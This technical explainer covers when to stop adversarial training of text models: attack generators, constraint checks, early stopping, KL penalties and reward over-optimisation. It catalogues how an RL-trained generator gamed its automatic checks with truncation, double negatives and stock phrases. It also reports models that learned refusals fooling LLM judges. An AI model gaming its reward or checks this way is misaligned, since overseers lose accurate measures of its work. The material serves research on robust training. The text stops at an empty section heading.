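# When to stop adversarial training of language models

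## What is adversarial training of a text model, and why is it hard to know when to stop?

Adversarial training is a group of machine-learning methods that use deliberately misleading inputs. For text models, it means either training a language model to write texts that fool another model, or training a model on such texts so that it resists them. As training continues, the attacking model fools its target more often but writes worse text, while the defended model resists more attacks but may become less useful. These trade-offs make it hard to know when to stop, and the standard method for deciding when to stop training can't be applied directly.

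A sentiment classifier is a model that labels text, such as a film review, as positive or negative. In *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018) gave one the sentence "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer", which it classified correctly. When their paraphrasing model reordered the sentence into "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure", the classifier got it wrong, although a human reader finds the same opinion in both.

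The classifier here is the victim model, the model that an attack tries to fool. The reordered sentence is an adversarial example, a text changed so that the victim model errs while the text keeps its meaning and stays acceptable. The meaning must stay the same because changing it can change the correct label. If an attacker replaces "no pleasure" with "great pleasure", the classifier is right to flip the label.

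*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) defines an adversarial example by a goal and a list of yes-or-no constraints, C₁ to Cₙ, each of which compares the changed text with the original. The most important constraints here require the true label to stay the same, the meaning to stay the same, and the language to be acceptable. Label and meaning usually change together, but not always. If the task is to tell Modern from Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the true label.

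A computer cannot check any of this directly, so other models estimate it. Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024), in *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, rejected a paraphrase in any of these cases:

- a language-inference model put the probability that it contradicted the original at 0.2 or more;
- its similarity to the original, computed from numerical encodings of the two sentences, fell below 0.8;
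- a third model put the probability that it was an acceptable sentence below 0.5.

They later added rules on sentence length and stock phrases such as "however" to prevent some reward hacking (raising a measured score in ways its designers did not intend).

How often an attack succeeds depends heavily on where its similarity thresholds are set. Morris and colleagues took an existing attack that swaps words for synonyms, raised its thresholds until they agreed with human judgement, and added a grammar checker. These changes reduced the attack's success rate from over 80% of inputs to under 20%.

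### Training the attacker and training the defender

Most attacks on text classifiers search for adversarial examples. A program changes a word, queries the victim model, changes another word, and starts over with each new sentence. An attack generator is instead a language model trained to write adversarial examples directly.

Roth and colleagues began with an ordinary paraphraser. In each round of training it wrote one paraphrase of each review, and the reward was larger the further the victim's confidence in the true label fell. A paraphrase that broke any constraint earned nothing. The training procedure then shifted the generator's weights towards the texts that had earned more, while the victim's weights stayed fixed. With 48 candidate paraphrases per film review and all the constraints in force, the untrained paraphraser had at least one success on 14.5% of test reviews. The best trained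 generator reached 85.5%. (Both figures come from beam search, a procedure that builds several high-probability texts in parallel.)

Training a defended model changes the classifier instead. Iyyer and colleagues used the simplest method, which is to paraphrase the training reviews, add the paraphrases to the training data under the original labels, and retrain. Before retraining, at least one of up to ten paraphrases fooled the classifier on 41.8% of held-out reviews. Retraining reduced this to 31.4% and barely changed accuracy on ordinary test reviews, which went from 83.1% to 83.0%. As they point out, the gain covers only the sentence patterns that their paraphraser used.

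They also wrote those paraphrases in advance, without reference to the classifier under training. The fuller form of the method makes fresh attacks against the classifier as it currently stands. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, give the standard formula for images. Carried over to text, it reads:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{i}\ \max_{x' \in A(x_i)}\ \ell\big(f_{\theta}(x'),\, y_i\big)$$

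The i-th training text is $x_i$, and $y_i$ is its true label. $A(x_i)$ is the set of allowed inputs, meaning every text that satisfies the constraints when compared with $x_i$. The classifier is $f$, its weights are $\theta$, and $f_\theta(x')$ is its output on the changed text $x'$. The loss $\ell$ grows as the output moves away from the true label. The maximum finds the allowed text with the highest loss, the sum adds up those losses over the training set, and the minimum finds the weights that make the total as small as possible.

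Suppose a review has three allowed paraphrases, and the classifier assigns probabilities of 0.90, 0.74 and 0.12 to the true label. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, so the three losses are 0.11, 0.30 and 2.12. Adversarial training adds only the largest of these, 2.12, to the total loss.

For images, $A(x_i)$ contains every picture that differs from the original by less than a fixed amount. A program can search for the worst change by following gradients, the slopes that show which small adjustment raises the loss fastest. The allowed paraphrases of a sentence are harder to define, and there are far too many to list. In practice, developers use an attack to approximate the maximum, so a defended model has trained only against the worst text that attack could find.

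### How training ordinarily ends

Early stopping, the standard method for ending a training run, requires three separate datasets. The model learns from the training set. The developer uses the validation set to check the model during the run, but the model does not learn from it. The developer leaves the test set untouched until the end. At regular intervals, often after each full pass through the training set (an epoch), the developer saves a copy of the model (a checkpoint) and measures its error on the validation set.

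Suppose the validation error after each of five epochs is 0.40, 0.31, 0.27, 0.29 and 0.33, while the training error falls throughout. The developer keeps the third checkpoint, which has the lowest validation error. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook, explains the later rise using the example of a network that tells cats from dogs. Such a network tends to learn the essential features first, because they drastically reduce the error. The validation error starts to rise when the network picks up spurious features that hold only in the training pictures. The developer should not use the test set to pick a checkpoint, because the choice would then be fitted to the test data and the test error would no longer be a fair estimate of performance on new examples.

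*Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022), a review, describes the ideal validation curve as an asymmetric U and the actual curve as noisy, with local dips that can trigger a stopping rule before the curve reaches its lowest point. Developers therefore usually set a "patience", the number of checks without improvement allowed before training stops.

The choice of what to plot also matters. In *Don't stop me now*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) distinguish the loss that drives training, the criterion that ranks checkpoints on the validation set, and the final metric by which people judge the model. They varied all three on 26 tabular datasets and two image datasets, and found no criterion that was best everywhere. When they picked a checkpoint after a full training run, ranking by the final metric often did as well as ranking by a loss, or better. When the same criterion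 also decided when to stop, ranking by the final metric could do worse, because training ends when the criterion stalls for a while, even if a better checkpoint would have followed. The tasks were all classification with known right answers and no attacker.

In ordinary deep learning, stopping late often does little harm. Rice and colleagues note that test performance tends to keep improving, so the best checkpoint is usually near the end. But they found that when image classifiers are trained on attacks, resistance to attacks on unseen images can fall while resistance on the training images still rises, an effect called robust overfitting.

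### What there is to measure

A validation curve needs a quantity on its vertical axis. For an attack generator there are several candidates.

**Attack success rate** is the share of attacked inputs for which the attack works. If a generator writes 48 candidates for each of 200 reviews, and at least one candidate works on 120 of them, the rate is 60%. This rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many candidates were tried per review. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), which deals with attacks that get chat models to answer requests they should refuse, shows that if each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. An attack that works one time in a hundred therefore has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts, and a 38% chance in 48. Candidates from a single generator are often near-copies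 of one another, so the formula tends to overstate how much extra attempts help, but they do raise the success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken careless comparisons of success rates to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another.

**Fluency** is how naturally a text reads. Researchers usually estimate it from the probability a language model assigns to the text. Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024), in *A Generative Adversarial Attack for Multilingual Text Classifiers*, use a score on which values closer to zero are better, with a strict threshold of −9 and a loose one of −11. Their generator's sentence "In my opinion, it keeps the wine cold!" scored −7.63 and passed both. A rival attack's ungrammatical sentence, "I not love that it keeps the wine cold",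 also passed both, with a better score of −7.11.

**Perplexity** is the most common form of such an estimate. It measures how surprising a text is to a language model, and lower values count as more fluent. For a text of T tokens (words or pieces of words), the formula is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\Big)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the language model gives to token $w_t$ after the tokens before it. If every token gets a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. If every token gets 1/200, it is 200.

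**KL divergence** (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far the trained generator's word probabilities have moved from those of the model it started from. Roth and colleagues compute it per token, as the average over generated texts of

$$\frac{1}{T}\big[\log p_{g}(x' \mid x) - \log p_{g^*}(x' \mid x)\big]$$

where $x$ is the original text, $x'$ the generated one, $g$ the trained generator and $g^*$ the starting model. If the generator typically gives each token it writes a probability of 0.5 where the starting model would have given 0.25, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69. A generator that has not changed scores zero. The starting model was a decent paraphraser, so a small divergence is some reassurance about the text, though it is a measure of distance travelled and says nothing direct about whether the destination is bad.

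### Why the ordinary rule does not carry over

Early stopping usually ends training when a single measure, such as validation loss, stops improving. Training an attack generator involves two measures, attack strength and text quality, and one can improve while the other gets worse. When Roth and colleagues trained their multilingual generator, short runs produced good text and weak attacks, while long runs produced stronger attacks and worse text. Suppose attacks from one checkpoint succeed on 40% of validation reviews at a perplexity of 30, and attacks from a later one succeed on 70% at a perplexity of 90. The choice between them depends on how much awkwardness is acceptable for the intended use. A tester who only wants to know whether a filter can fail might take the later checkpoint. Someone who wants training data for a defended model has reason to be pickier, because a garbled review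 whose true label has changed would give the classifier a wrongly labeled example.

Defended models show a similar conflict. Morris and colleagues found that training classifiers on the output of the original synonym-swapping attack lowered their accuracy, while training on the output of a stricter version did not. Iyyer and colleagues also retrained their sentiment classifier on paraphrases made by translating sentences into Czech and back. Its accuracy fell by 0.8 points, and the share of reviews on which such paraphrases fooled it fell only from 20.2% to 20.0%.

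The developer also can't rely on the training loss, because it doesn't reliably track attack strength or text quality. At each position in a sentence, a generator produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Picking one token breaks the chain of derivatives that training relies on. The multilingual method avoids this by giving the victim a weighted average of token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a model. If the generator puts 0.6 on "dull" and 0.4 on "slow", the victim receives a blend that corresponds to no word, and the loss reflects its response to that blend. The finished text contains one word or the other, and the victim may respond to it quite differently.

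The loss is also designed to ignore some differences between generators. In the multilingual method, the term for similarity to the original drops to zero once similarity reaches 0.75, so it doesn't distinguish a generator at 0.76 from one at 0.95. For the film-review generator, the mismatch is between training and validation, because training scores one paraphrase per review, while validation draws 48 and checks whether any of them works.

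Finally, developers have no reference text to compare the output with. A translation system's output can be compared with a human translation, but nobody has written down the correct adversarial version of a given film review, and there may be hundreds of them or none. Developers have to use measures that need no reference text, and nearly all of these rely on the outputs of other models. People can check a sample, but they are too slow and too expensive to use at every checkpoint. When workers hired online labelled 100 of the adversarial reviews from Iyyer and colleagues' reordering model, 77.1% were valid. For the constraint-enforcing generator, Roth and colleagues ran a small blind check on financial news, with three of the authors as judges. The untrained paraphraser had kept the true label every time. After training, its success rate was about eight times higher, but it kept the true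 label in 59% of cases, and every text that lost the label had passed the automatic test for contradiction.

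## Why does an attack generator write worse text the longer it is trained?

An attack generator's text gets worse because training measures attack success directly but text quality only through automatic checks. Many texts pass those checks even though a reader would find them ungrammatical or notice that their meaning has changed. The longer training runs, the more of these texts the generator finds. Most of the direct evidence comes from two studies that Roth and colleagues published in 2024, one on English text and one on five languages.

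### The two generators

Roth and colleagues trained the English generator on two collections of short texts. One contains extracts from film reviews, labelled positive or negative, with 2,972 texts for training, 367 for validation and 359 for testing. The other, Financial PhraseBank, contains fragments of financial news, labelled positive, neutral or negative, with 1,370 texts for training, 167 for validation and 159 for testing. The victims were two small sentiment classifiers, DistilBERT for the reviews and DistilRoBERTa for the news. The researchers left out training texts that the victim already misclassified, and all texts longer than 32 tokens. The generator began as Parrot, a public paraphraser built on the T5 language model.

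For the multilingual generator, Roth and colleagues used Amazon product reviews in English, German, French and Spanish (5,000 for training) and tweets in the same languages plus Arabic (about 4,300 for training). The victim model was a multilingual DistilBERT, fine-tuned separately on each dataset. The generator started from mT5, which had not been trained to paraphrase, so they first trained it to do so on 100,000 sentence pairs per language.

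The English generator needs only the victim's confidence scores, while the multilingual one needs the victim's weights.

### Training by trial and error

The English generator learns by reinforcement learning, with a method called REINFORCE with baseline. If a paraphrase earns more than usual for that review, training makes it more likely, and if it earns less, less likely. The reward is

$$r(x,x') = \max\big(0,\ \min(10,\ 35\,\delta\,v)\big)$$

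where $v$ is the fall in the victim's confidence in the true label when the paraphrase $x'$ replaces the original $x$. The factor $\delta$ is 1 if the paraphrase meets every constraint and 0 if it fails any of them. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\big(r(x,x') - b(x) - 0.4\,D_{KL}\big)\cdot\frac{1}{T}\log p_g(x'\mid x)$$

The baseline $b(x)$ is the average reward of the candidates the generator wrote for the same review at the last validation check. $D_{KL}$ is the per-token KL divergence from the starting paraphraser, and $T$ is the length of the paraphrase in tokens.

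Suppose the victim's confidence in the true label falls from 0.95 to 0.80 and the paraphrase meets every constraint. The reward is 35 × 0.15 = 5.25. With a baseline of 3 and a divergence of 0.5, the bracketed term is 5.25 − 3 − 0.2 = 2.05, so training raises the probability of that paraphrase. If the paraphrase had failed a constraint, the term would be −3.2, and training would lower its probability.

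The constraints are all-or-nothing, so a paraphrase with a similarity of 0.81 to the original gets the same reward as one with 0.99. Training therefore doesn't reward the generator for writing better text than the thresholds require. The reward also reaches its cap of 10 once the victim's confidence in the correct label has fallen by about 0.29. If that confidence drops from 0.95 to 0.66 on a film review, the generator gets the full reward even though the victim still classifies the review correctly.

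### Training through the victim

The multilingual generator learns by backpropagation, which means that the training signal passes back from the victim, through the blended tokens that the victim receives, to the generator's weights. Before blending, a technique called Gumbel-softmax adds random noise to the generator's token probabilities, so that training explores different wordings. The models divide text into tokens differently, so a fixed matrix translates the generator's vocabulary into that of each other model. For each original and its paraphrase, training tries to maximise

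$$o(x,x') = \alpha_v\,t(v) + \alpha_s\,t(s) - \alpha_l\,t^*(l) - \alpha_{KL}\,t^*(D_{KL})$$

The operators $t$ and $t^*$ switch a term off on one side of a threshold. (Roth and colleagues print the language term with a plus sign. They define it as a loss of confidence, though, and subtract it in their stopping score, so the minus sign is presumably what they meant.)

| Term | What it measures | Weight for reviews / tweets | When it counts |
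|---|---|---|---|
| Victim, $v$ | fall in the victim's confidence in the true label | 15 / 15 | until the fall reaches 0.5 with two labels, 0.67 with three |
| Similarity, $s$ | closeness in meaning to the original | 20 / 25 | below 0.75 |
| Language, $l$ | loss of confidence that the text is in the original's language | 20 / 20 | above 0 |
| KL divergence | distance from the starting paraphraser, per token | 1 / 4 | above 2 |

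The loss for a batch of texts is the negative of the average objective, plus a diversity penalty with a weight of 0.1 for reviews and 10 for tweets. This penalty compares how much the generated texts resemble one another with how much the originals do. It grows if the generator starts writing nearly the same text for every input.

Roth and colleagues remark that longer training gives stronger attacks and worse text, but they published no curve, so it is unknown how large the trade-off is or whether quality falls steadily or all at once. The closest they come to a measurement over time is in the English study, where they counted the distinct pairs of neighbouring words in the generated text after every epoch. The count fell markedly during training when the generator sampled its words at random, but stayed roughly level with three other ways of producing candidates. They suggest that the generator's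 probabilities concentrate on fewer tokens as training continues. This reduces the variety of the text but does not necessarily make it worse.

### Texts that satisfy only the checks

Automatic checks are measurable proxies for what the developer wants. Suppose one paraphrase in 200 ends in a phrase that confuses the victim model, and the paraphrase passes every check. It receives a reward of 10 when the average is 1, so training raises the probability of every token in that paraphrase. In the next epoch, the generator produces the phrase more often and receives more reward for it. The reward is the same whether the phrase makes the text a better adversarial example or only exploits a flaw in the checks, so training can't distinguish between the two.

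Roth and colleagues recorded what their English generator tried during training, using a film review that reads "safe conduct, however ambitious and well-intentioned, fails to hit the entertainment bull's-eye". The table shows some of these attempts.

| Trick | What happens to the review | What is wrong with the result |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | it stops after "well-intentioned" | the criticism has gone |
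| Very short sentences | only "safe conduct." remains | no opinion is left |
| Contradiction | "fails to hit" becomes "hit" | the opinion is reversed |
| Double negative | "fails to hit" becomes "fails to fail to hit" | the opinion is reversed |
| Padding | "and" appears six times at the end | no one would write it |
| Contrast phrases | "although" goes in front, "nonetheless" at the end | the criticism is softer and the grammar broken |

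The generator also inserted phone numbers, changed capital letters and translated single words into French. Only some of these behaviours broke the constraints. The catalogue doesn't record how often each occurred, or when in training.

Roth and colleagues had to adjust the reward repeatedly in the early stages, and eventually added two constraints. The paraphrase had to be within 30 characters of the original's length, which ruled out very short sentences. It also could not begin or end with a linking contrast phrase such as "however", unless the original did. *A Multi-Faceted Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, an earlier short account of this work by Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues, claims only that the reward avoids "many" reward-hacking failures.

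It clearly did not avoid all of them. Roth and colleagues print eight candidates that the trained generator produced with beam search for a review complaining of "unlikable characters". All eight end in "but there is something" or a shortened version of it, which softens the criticism much as "nonetheless" did. For a news item about a company cutting up to ten jobs, all eight beam-search candidates mention success, as in "will also see success in reducing a maximum of 10 jobs".

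They observed that such phrases recur across many inputs, and they would have preferred paraphrases tailored to each text. But the reward favors stock phrases, because one that fools the victim on hundreds of reviews is reinforced each time, while a tailored rewording is reinforced only on the review it was written for.

In the multilingual study, the generator made different errors depending on which check Roth and colleagues removed. Without the similarity term, it turned a review praising raw cashews into "I'm going to eat these raw cashiers". It mixed Spanish into German when they removed the language term.

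Even the full set of checks lets serious errors through. One published example of a successful attack starts from a French review that describes a new battery as barely better than the old one and ends with the word "disappointing". The generator's version describes the new battery as much better. The victim model changed its label from negative to positive, which was correct because the opinion had changed. Yet the text passed all the thresholds for fluency, language and similarity.

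### What human readers found

The blind check on financial news gives some idea of how often labels changed this way in the English study. Roth and colleagues used 41 originals and included the trained generator, the untrained paraphraser and the strongest search-based attack they had tested, which replaces, adds and deletes words. The three co-authors decided by majority whether each text would affect a stock price the same way as its original.

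The search-based attack kept the true label in 50% of cases, against 59% for the generator and 100% for the untrained paraphraser. With so few originals, the nine-point gap between the two attacks could easily be chance. The drop from 100% to 59% is much larger, but the untrained paraphraser had succeeded on only 18 of the 41 originals, and these may have been easier to attack without changing the meaning. The check also covered only one finished generator, so it can't be used to tell how the share changed during training.

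### The over-optimisation law

Developers of chat models met the same problem on a larger scale. They often train a model to score highly with a reward model, a second model that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when this training goes on for too long. Human ratings are expensive, so they used the score from a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict its preferences. Then they trained a language model to score highly with one of the smaller models and tracked how the true reward changed.

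The score from the small reward model kept rising, while the true reward rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, they found that the true reward followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{KL}}$$

where $D_{KL}$ is the divergence from the starting model, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.5, the true reward peaks at 1.36 when the divergence is about 7.4. It is down to 0.98 at a divergence of 25, and back at zero, no better than the starting model, at about 55.

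Gao and colleagues connect the two constants with different faults in the proxy. If the proxy were simply the true reward plus random noise, training would partly select texts that scored well because of the noise. With equal amounts of noise and signal, only half of any gain in the proxy would be real, but the true reward would keep rising. They attribute this kind of shortfall to $\alpha$. The eventual fall, governed mostly by $\beta$, occurs because training pushes the model towards texts unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for instance, the proxy would keep giving higher scores to longer answers well past the point where length helps.

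They also tested a simpler method, which generates many answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Asked what is full of holes but still holds water, the model's best answer out of 10 was "A sponge". The best out of 100 was a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score and a much lower true one. (Single questions are noisy. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, which beat the sponge on both scores.)

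This applies only partly to attack generators. The victim's confidence really does drop, so attack strength need not fall as training continues. The proxies are the checks on meaning and grammar, and the true reward would be the share of attacks that fool the victim and that a person would also accept. Roth and colleagues did not track that share during training in either of their studies, so its peak is unknown.

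The checkers' small size may also contribute. Gao and colleagues found that $\beta$ shrank smoothly as the proxy grew, so larger proxies stayed reliable for longer. In the English study, the contradiction checker takes up 54 megabytes and the grammar checker 47, while the generator takes up 892. Roth and colleagues chose small checkers for speed and memory, and they expected larger ones to do better.

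Later work has largely confirmed the rise and fall, though the exact formula is less certain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, but a quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about as well.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, also accounted for the amount of data used to train the proxy. In their account, the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of human comparisons that trained the proxy and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. Once $K$ passes about $\log M$, moving further from the starting model brings no more real improvement and risks making the results worse. More data also helps little, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range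 they tested, raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40%. The formula fitted their results closely, although for the smallest proxies they could not distinguish $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$. They tested it by selecting or reweighting finished answers and left training a model to future work.

The most important correction is that the score treated as the true reward can also be fooled. Gao and colleagues had warned that their law might break down once models could actively manipulate the proxy. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated the design with current models, using gpt-oss-120b, a large open model, as the gold-standard judge. Training against small judges that scored immediately produced the familiar rise and fall in the gold-standard score. Training against small judges that reasoned before scoring produced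 models that the gold-standard judge rated very highly, but these models had learned to refuse requests in a way that fooled both judges. The same trick worked on a public benchmark with a different judge, where a model with 8 billion parameters won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash. A developer watching only the gold-standard score would have seen no reason to stop. The same could happen with an attack generator if the models that produce the validation score can be fooled in the same ways as the training checks.

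### Can a KL penalty replace stopping?

A KL penalty keeps the generator close to a model that wrote acceptable text. Both of Roth and colleagues' generators had this penalty and still needed a stopping rule.

The penalties were also weak. In the English study, the penalty for a per-token divergence of 2 is 0.8, while the maximum reward is 10. The penalty matters most once nearly every paraphrase of a review gets the maximum reward, because the reward minus the baseline is then close to zero. In the multilingual study, there is no penalty until the divergence passes 2, when the generator typically gives each token it writes about seven times the probability that the starting model would.

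A heavier penalty would keep the generator closer to its starting point, but Gao and colleagues found that this worked no better than stopping early. Whatever the penalty's weight, the true reward depended only on how far the model had moved. The penalty made training settle at a shorter distance, where an unpenalised run would also have ended if stopped sooner. At a given distance, the penalised runs had higher proxy scores but no higher true reward. Gao and colleagues caution that the result may be sensitive to the training settings.

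*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) found that raising the penalty weight from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward and improved the win rate, and that lowering the cap on the reward did the same. This seems to suggest that a penalty does more than stopping early does, but we would expect the same result if the heavier penalty simply ended the run closer to the peak. An experiment has to compare models at the same distance from the starting model to tell these explanations apart.

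*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) raises the more basic objection that a KL limit shrinks the set of models training can reach, but training still maximises the same faulty proxy within that set. The phrase "But there is something" is fluent English and can't be very improbable under the starting paraphraser, so a generator can adopt it with a modest increase in KL.

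The usual form of the penalty also does little to keep the text varied. It averages over texts that the trained model writes, so it doesn't directly penalise the model for abandoning texts it used to write. *ARMOR* (2026) tested the penalty in the phase where over-optimisation begins, measuring distance from the best model so far. It attributes the penalty's failure at ordinary weights to this tendency to let the model concentrate on a few outputs. At a very high weight, the penalty discouraged all changes, including useful ones.

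How well a penalty prevents harm depends partly on the kind of error in the reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that a penalty can work well when very large errors are vanishingly rare. When they are more common (a "heavy-tailed" distribution), a model can reach an enormous reward while staying close to the starting model and being no more useful. In the reward models the paper examined, very large errors appeared to be rare. The English generator's reward is capped at 10, so it cannot grow this way, but the tricks in the catalogue worked without an enormous reward.

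The penalty's effect also depends on the starting model. In *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training without a strong penalty made reward hacking rarer than in the starting model. Raising the penalty weight to 0.3 cancelled that benefit and cut accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821. A penalty of this kind helps only if the starting model's mix of honest and hacked answers is better than the one training would reach. An attack generator probably meets this condition, since the untrained paraphraser kept the true label every time in the human check. But that paraphraser rarely fooled the victim, so the penalty also weakens the attacks.

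Some developers have dropped the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), a method for training models to reason, leaves it out because such models have to end up very different from the starting model. A program can check its reward, which is whether the final answer is correct, but there is no such check for whether a paraphrase has kept its meaning.

A penalty on large gradients may be a better restraint. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that hacked rewards tend to sit on sharp peaks, where a small change in the text changes the reward a great deal. In one of their runs, the gradient grew sharply just as the true reward collapsed. Penalising large gradients prevented the collapse, and across their experiments it worked better than a KL penalty. They leave open whether it also keeps training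 out of flat regions where the proxy is wrong, and a stock phrase that fools the victim in many different sentences may well lie in such a region.

If Gao and colleagues' result holds for attack generators, stopping early also takes less compute than using a penalty. During a single run without a penalty, the generator moves through a range of distances from the starting model, and the developer can save checkpoints along the way. A penalty requires a separate run for every weight tried, and the developer still has to choose the best of the resulting generators.

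## How can attack strength and text quality be combined in one score?

Developers can combine attack strength and text quality by taking a weighted sum, multiplying them, or counting only the successful attacks that pass every quality check. They can also keep the two measures separate and discard a checkpoint only when another beats it on both. With each method, developers have to decide how much quality to give up for a stronger attack, although the formula can hide that decision. All four methods also rely on automatic estimates of meaning and fluency, which human readers often disagree with.

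### A weighted sum

Roth and colleagues used a weighted sum to decide when to stop training their multilingual generator. The stopping score of one candidate text is

$$7\,v + 0.75\,s - l - 0.6\,D_{KL}$$

where the symbols mean the same as in the training objective: $v$ is the fall in the victim's confidence, $s$ is similarity, $l$ is the loss of language confidence and $D_{KL}$ is the KL divergence. They generated 16 candidates for each validation text and averaged the score over all of them, including those that failed to fool the victim.

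Suppose two checkpoints have the following average values.

| Term | Weight | Checkpoint A: value and points | Checkpoint B: value and points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in victim's confidence | 7 | 0.30, +2.10 | 0.55, +3.85 |
| Similarity | 0.75 | 0.85, +0.64 | 0.60, +0.45 |
| Loss of language confidence | −1 | 0.02, −0.02 | 0.10, −0.10 |
| KL divergence | −0.6 | 0.5, −0.30 | 1.5, −0.90 |
| **Score** | | **2.42** | **3.30** |

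B is clearly better by this score, but its typical text has a similarity of 0.60, which is too low to pass the English study's threshold of 0.8.

The weights explain the difference. Raising similarity from 0 to 1 adds 0.75 points, and the generator can gain the same amount by lowering the victim's confidence by another 0.107 (0.75 divided by 7). Even if B's texts had zero similarity to the originals, B would score 2.85 and beat A. The KL term gives more protection because it has no upper limit, although fluent stock phrases can evade it, as they can in training.

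Roth and colleagues set these weights by hand, adjusting them after reading generated texts and looking at validation results. They tuned the training weights separately for reviews and tweets because they doubted that one set would suit both, but they list only one set for the stopping score. Different weights could have changed the result. With a weight of 3 on the victim's confidence instead of 7, A would score higher than B, 1.22 to 1.10.

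The sum also measures how far the victim's confidence falls rather than how often attacks succeed. Suppose one checkpoint lowers the victim's confidence in the true label from 0.95 to 0.65 on every review, and another lowers it from 0.95 to 0.05 on a third of the reviews and doesn't change it on the rest. The average fall is 0.30 in both cases, so both get 2.1 points for attack strength. With two labels, the first checkpoint never changes the victim's prediction, while the second changes it on a third of the reviews.

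Confidence is still useful because it falls as a generator makes progress, even before the generator has fooled the victim. The success rate changes only when a label flips, so it moves in jumps on a small validation set.

### Counting only the attacks that pass every check

For the English generator, Roth and colleagues used a success rate that doesn't allow quality to be traded for attack strength. With 48 candidates for each of N original texts, it is

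$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_{1\le j\le 48}\ F(x'_{ij})\,\delta(x_i,x'_{ij})$$

Here $F$ is 1 if the victim misclassifies the candidate and 0 otherwise, and $\delta$ is the same all-or-nothing constraint factor as in the reward. An original counts as a success if at least one of its candidates fools the victim and meets the constraints.

A candidate with a similarity of 0.79 therefore does not count as a success, however badly it fools the victim. But neither the rate nor the reward reflects changes above the thresholds. If the similarity of the successful texts falls from 0.95 to 0.81 over ten epochs, the rate stays the same, and the developer gets no warning until texts drop below 0.8 and the rate falls.

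The generator trained against the same constraints, so its success rate can rise either because it writes better adversarial examples or because it becomes better at getting past those constraints. The blind check on financial news suggests that the second effect was substantial.

Roth and colleagues also tested the method on questions, which the victim model classifies by the type of answer they call for. One successful attack changed "Where does one find Rider College?" to "How does one find Rider College?" As they point out, this is closer to the original than a rival attack's "So does one find Rider College?" But the new question calls for directions instead of a place, so the correct category has arguably changed along with the victim's prediction.

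For the multilingual generator, Roth and colleagues reported a "validated success rate". This is the share of originals for which the attack flips the victim's label and the text also meets three minimum scores:

- similarity of at least 0.6, measured by BERTScore, which compares two texts token by token;
- confidence of at least 0.5 from a language detector that the text is in the original's language;
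- fluency of at least −9 (strict) or −11 (loose), measured by BARTScore, the likelihood that a multilingual language model assigns to the text.

Roth and colleagues based the similarity threshold on the untrained paraphraser's texts, which scored about 0.65. They set it slightly below that score to allow the trained generator some leeway.

Loosening the fluency threshold can only raise the rate, and their charts show higher values at the loose threshold than at the strict one. It can also change which checkpoint scores higher. Suppose two checkpoints each flip the label on five reviews out of ten, and all ten resulting texts pass the other two checks. The first checkpoint's fluency scores are −7.1, −8.4, −9.3, −10.2 and −10.8, and the second's are −8.0, −8.2, −8.8, −11.5 and −12.0. The second checkpoint leads 30% to 20% at the strict threshold, but the first leads 50% to 30% at the loose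 one.

A single threshold may also be stricter for some texts than for others. The two word-replacing attacks in the comparison did worse in German. Roth and colleagues attribute this partly to the German texts being short, since one odd word lowers the fluency score of a short text more than that of a long one.

The rate counts only one text per original, chosen from 32 candidates. It is the candidate with the highest text quality among those that flip the label, where text quality is the stopping score without its victim term. This measure of quality doesn't include BARTScore, so the chosen candidate can fail the fluency threshold when another would have passed.

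The multilingual study trained on one measure, stopped on a second and reported a third. In the training objective for reviews, a gain in similarity counts about 1.3 times as much as an equal fall in the victim's confidence, as long as similarity is below its threshold. In the stopping score, it counts about a tenth as much. The third measure uses similarity and fluency models that the generator never trained against, so the generator had no chance to learn their weaknesses. However, the checkpoint with the highest stopping score may not have the highest validated success rate. The stopping score also has no separate term for fluency, so a run can continue while more and more of its texts fall below −9.

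### A product

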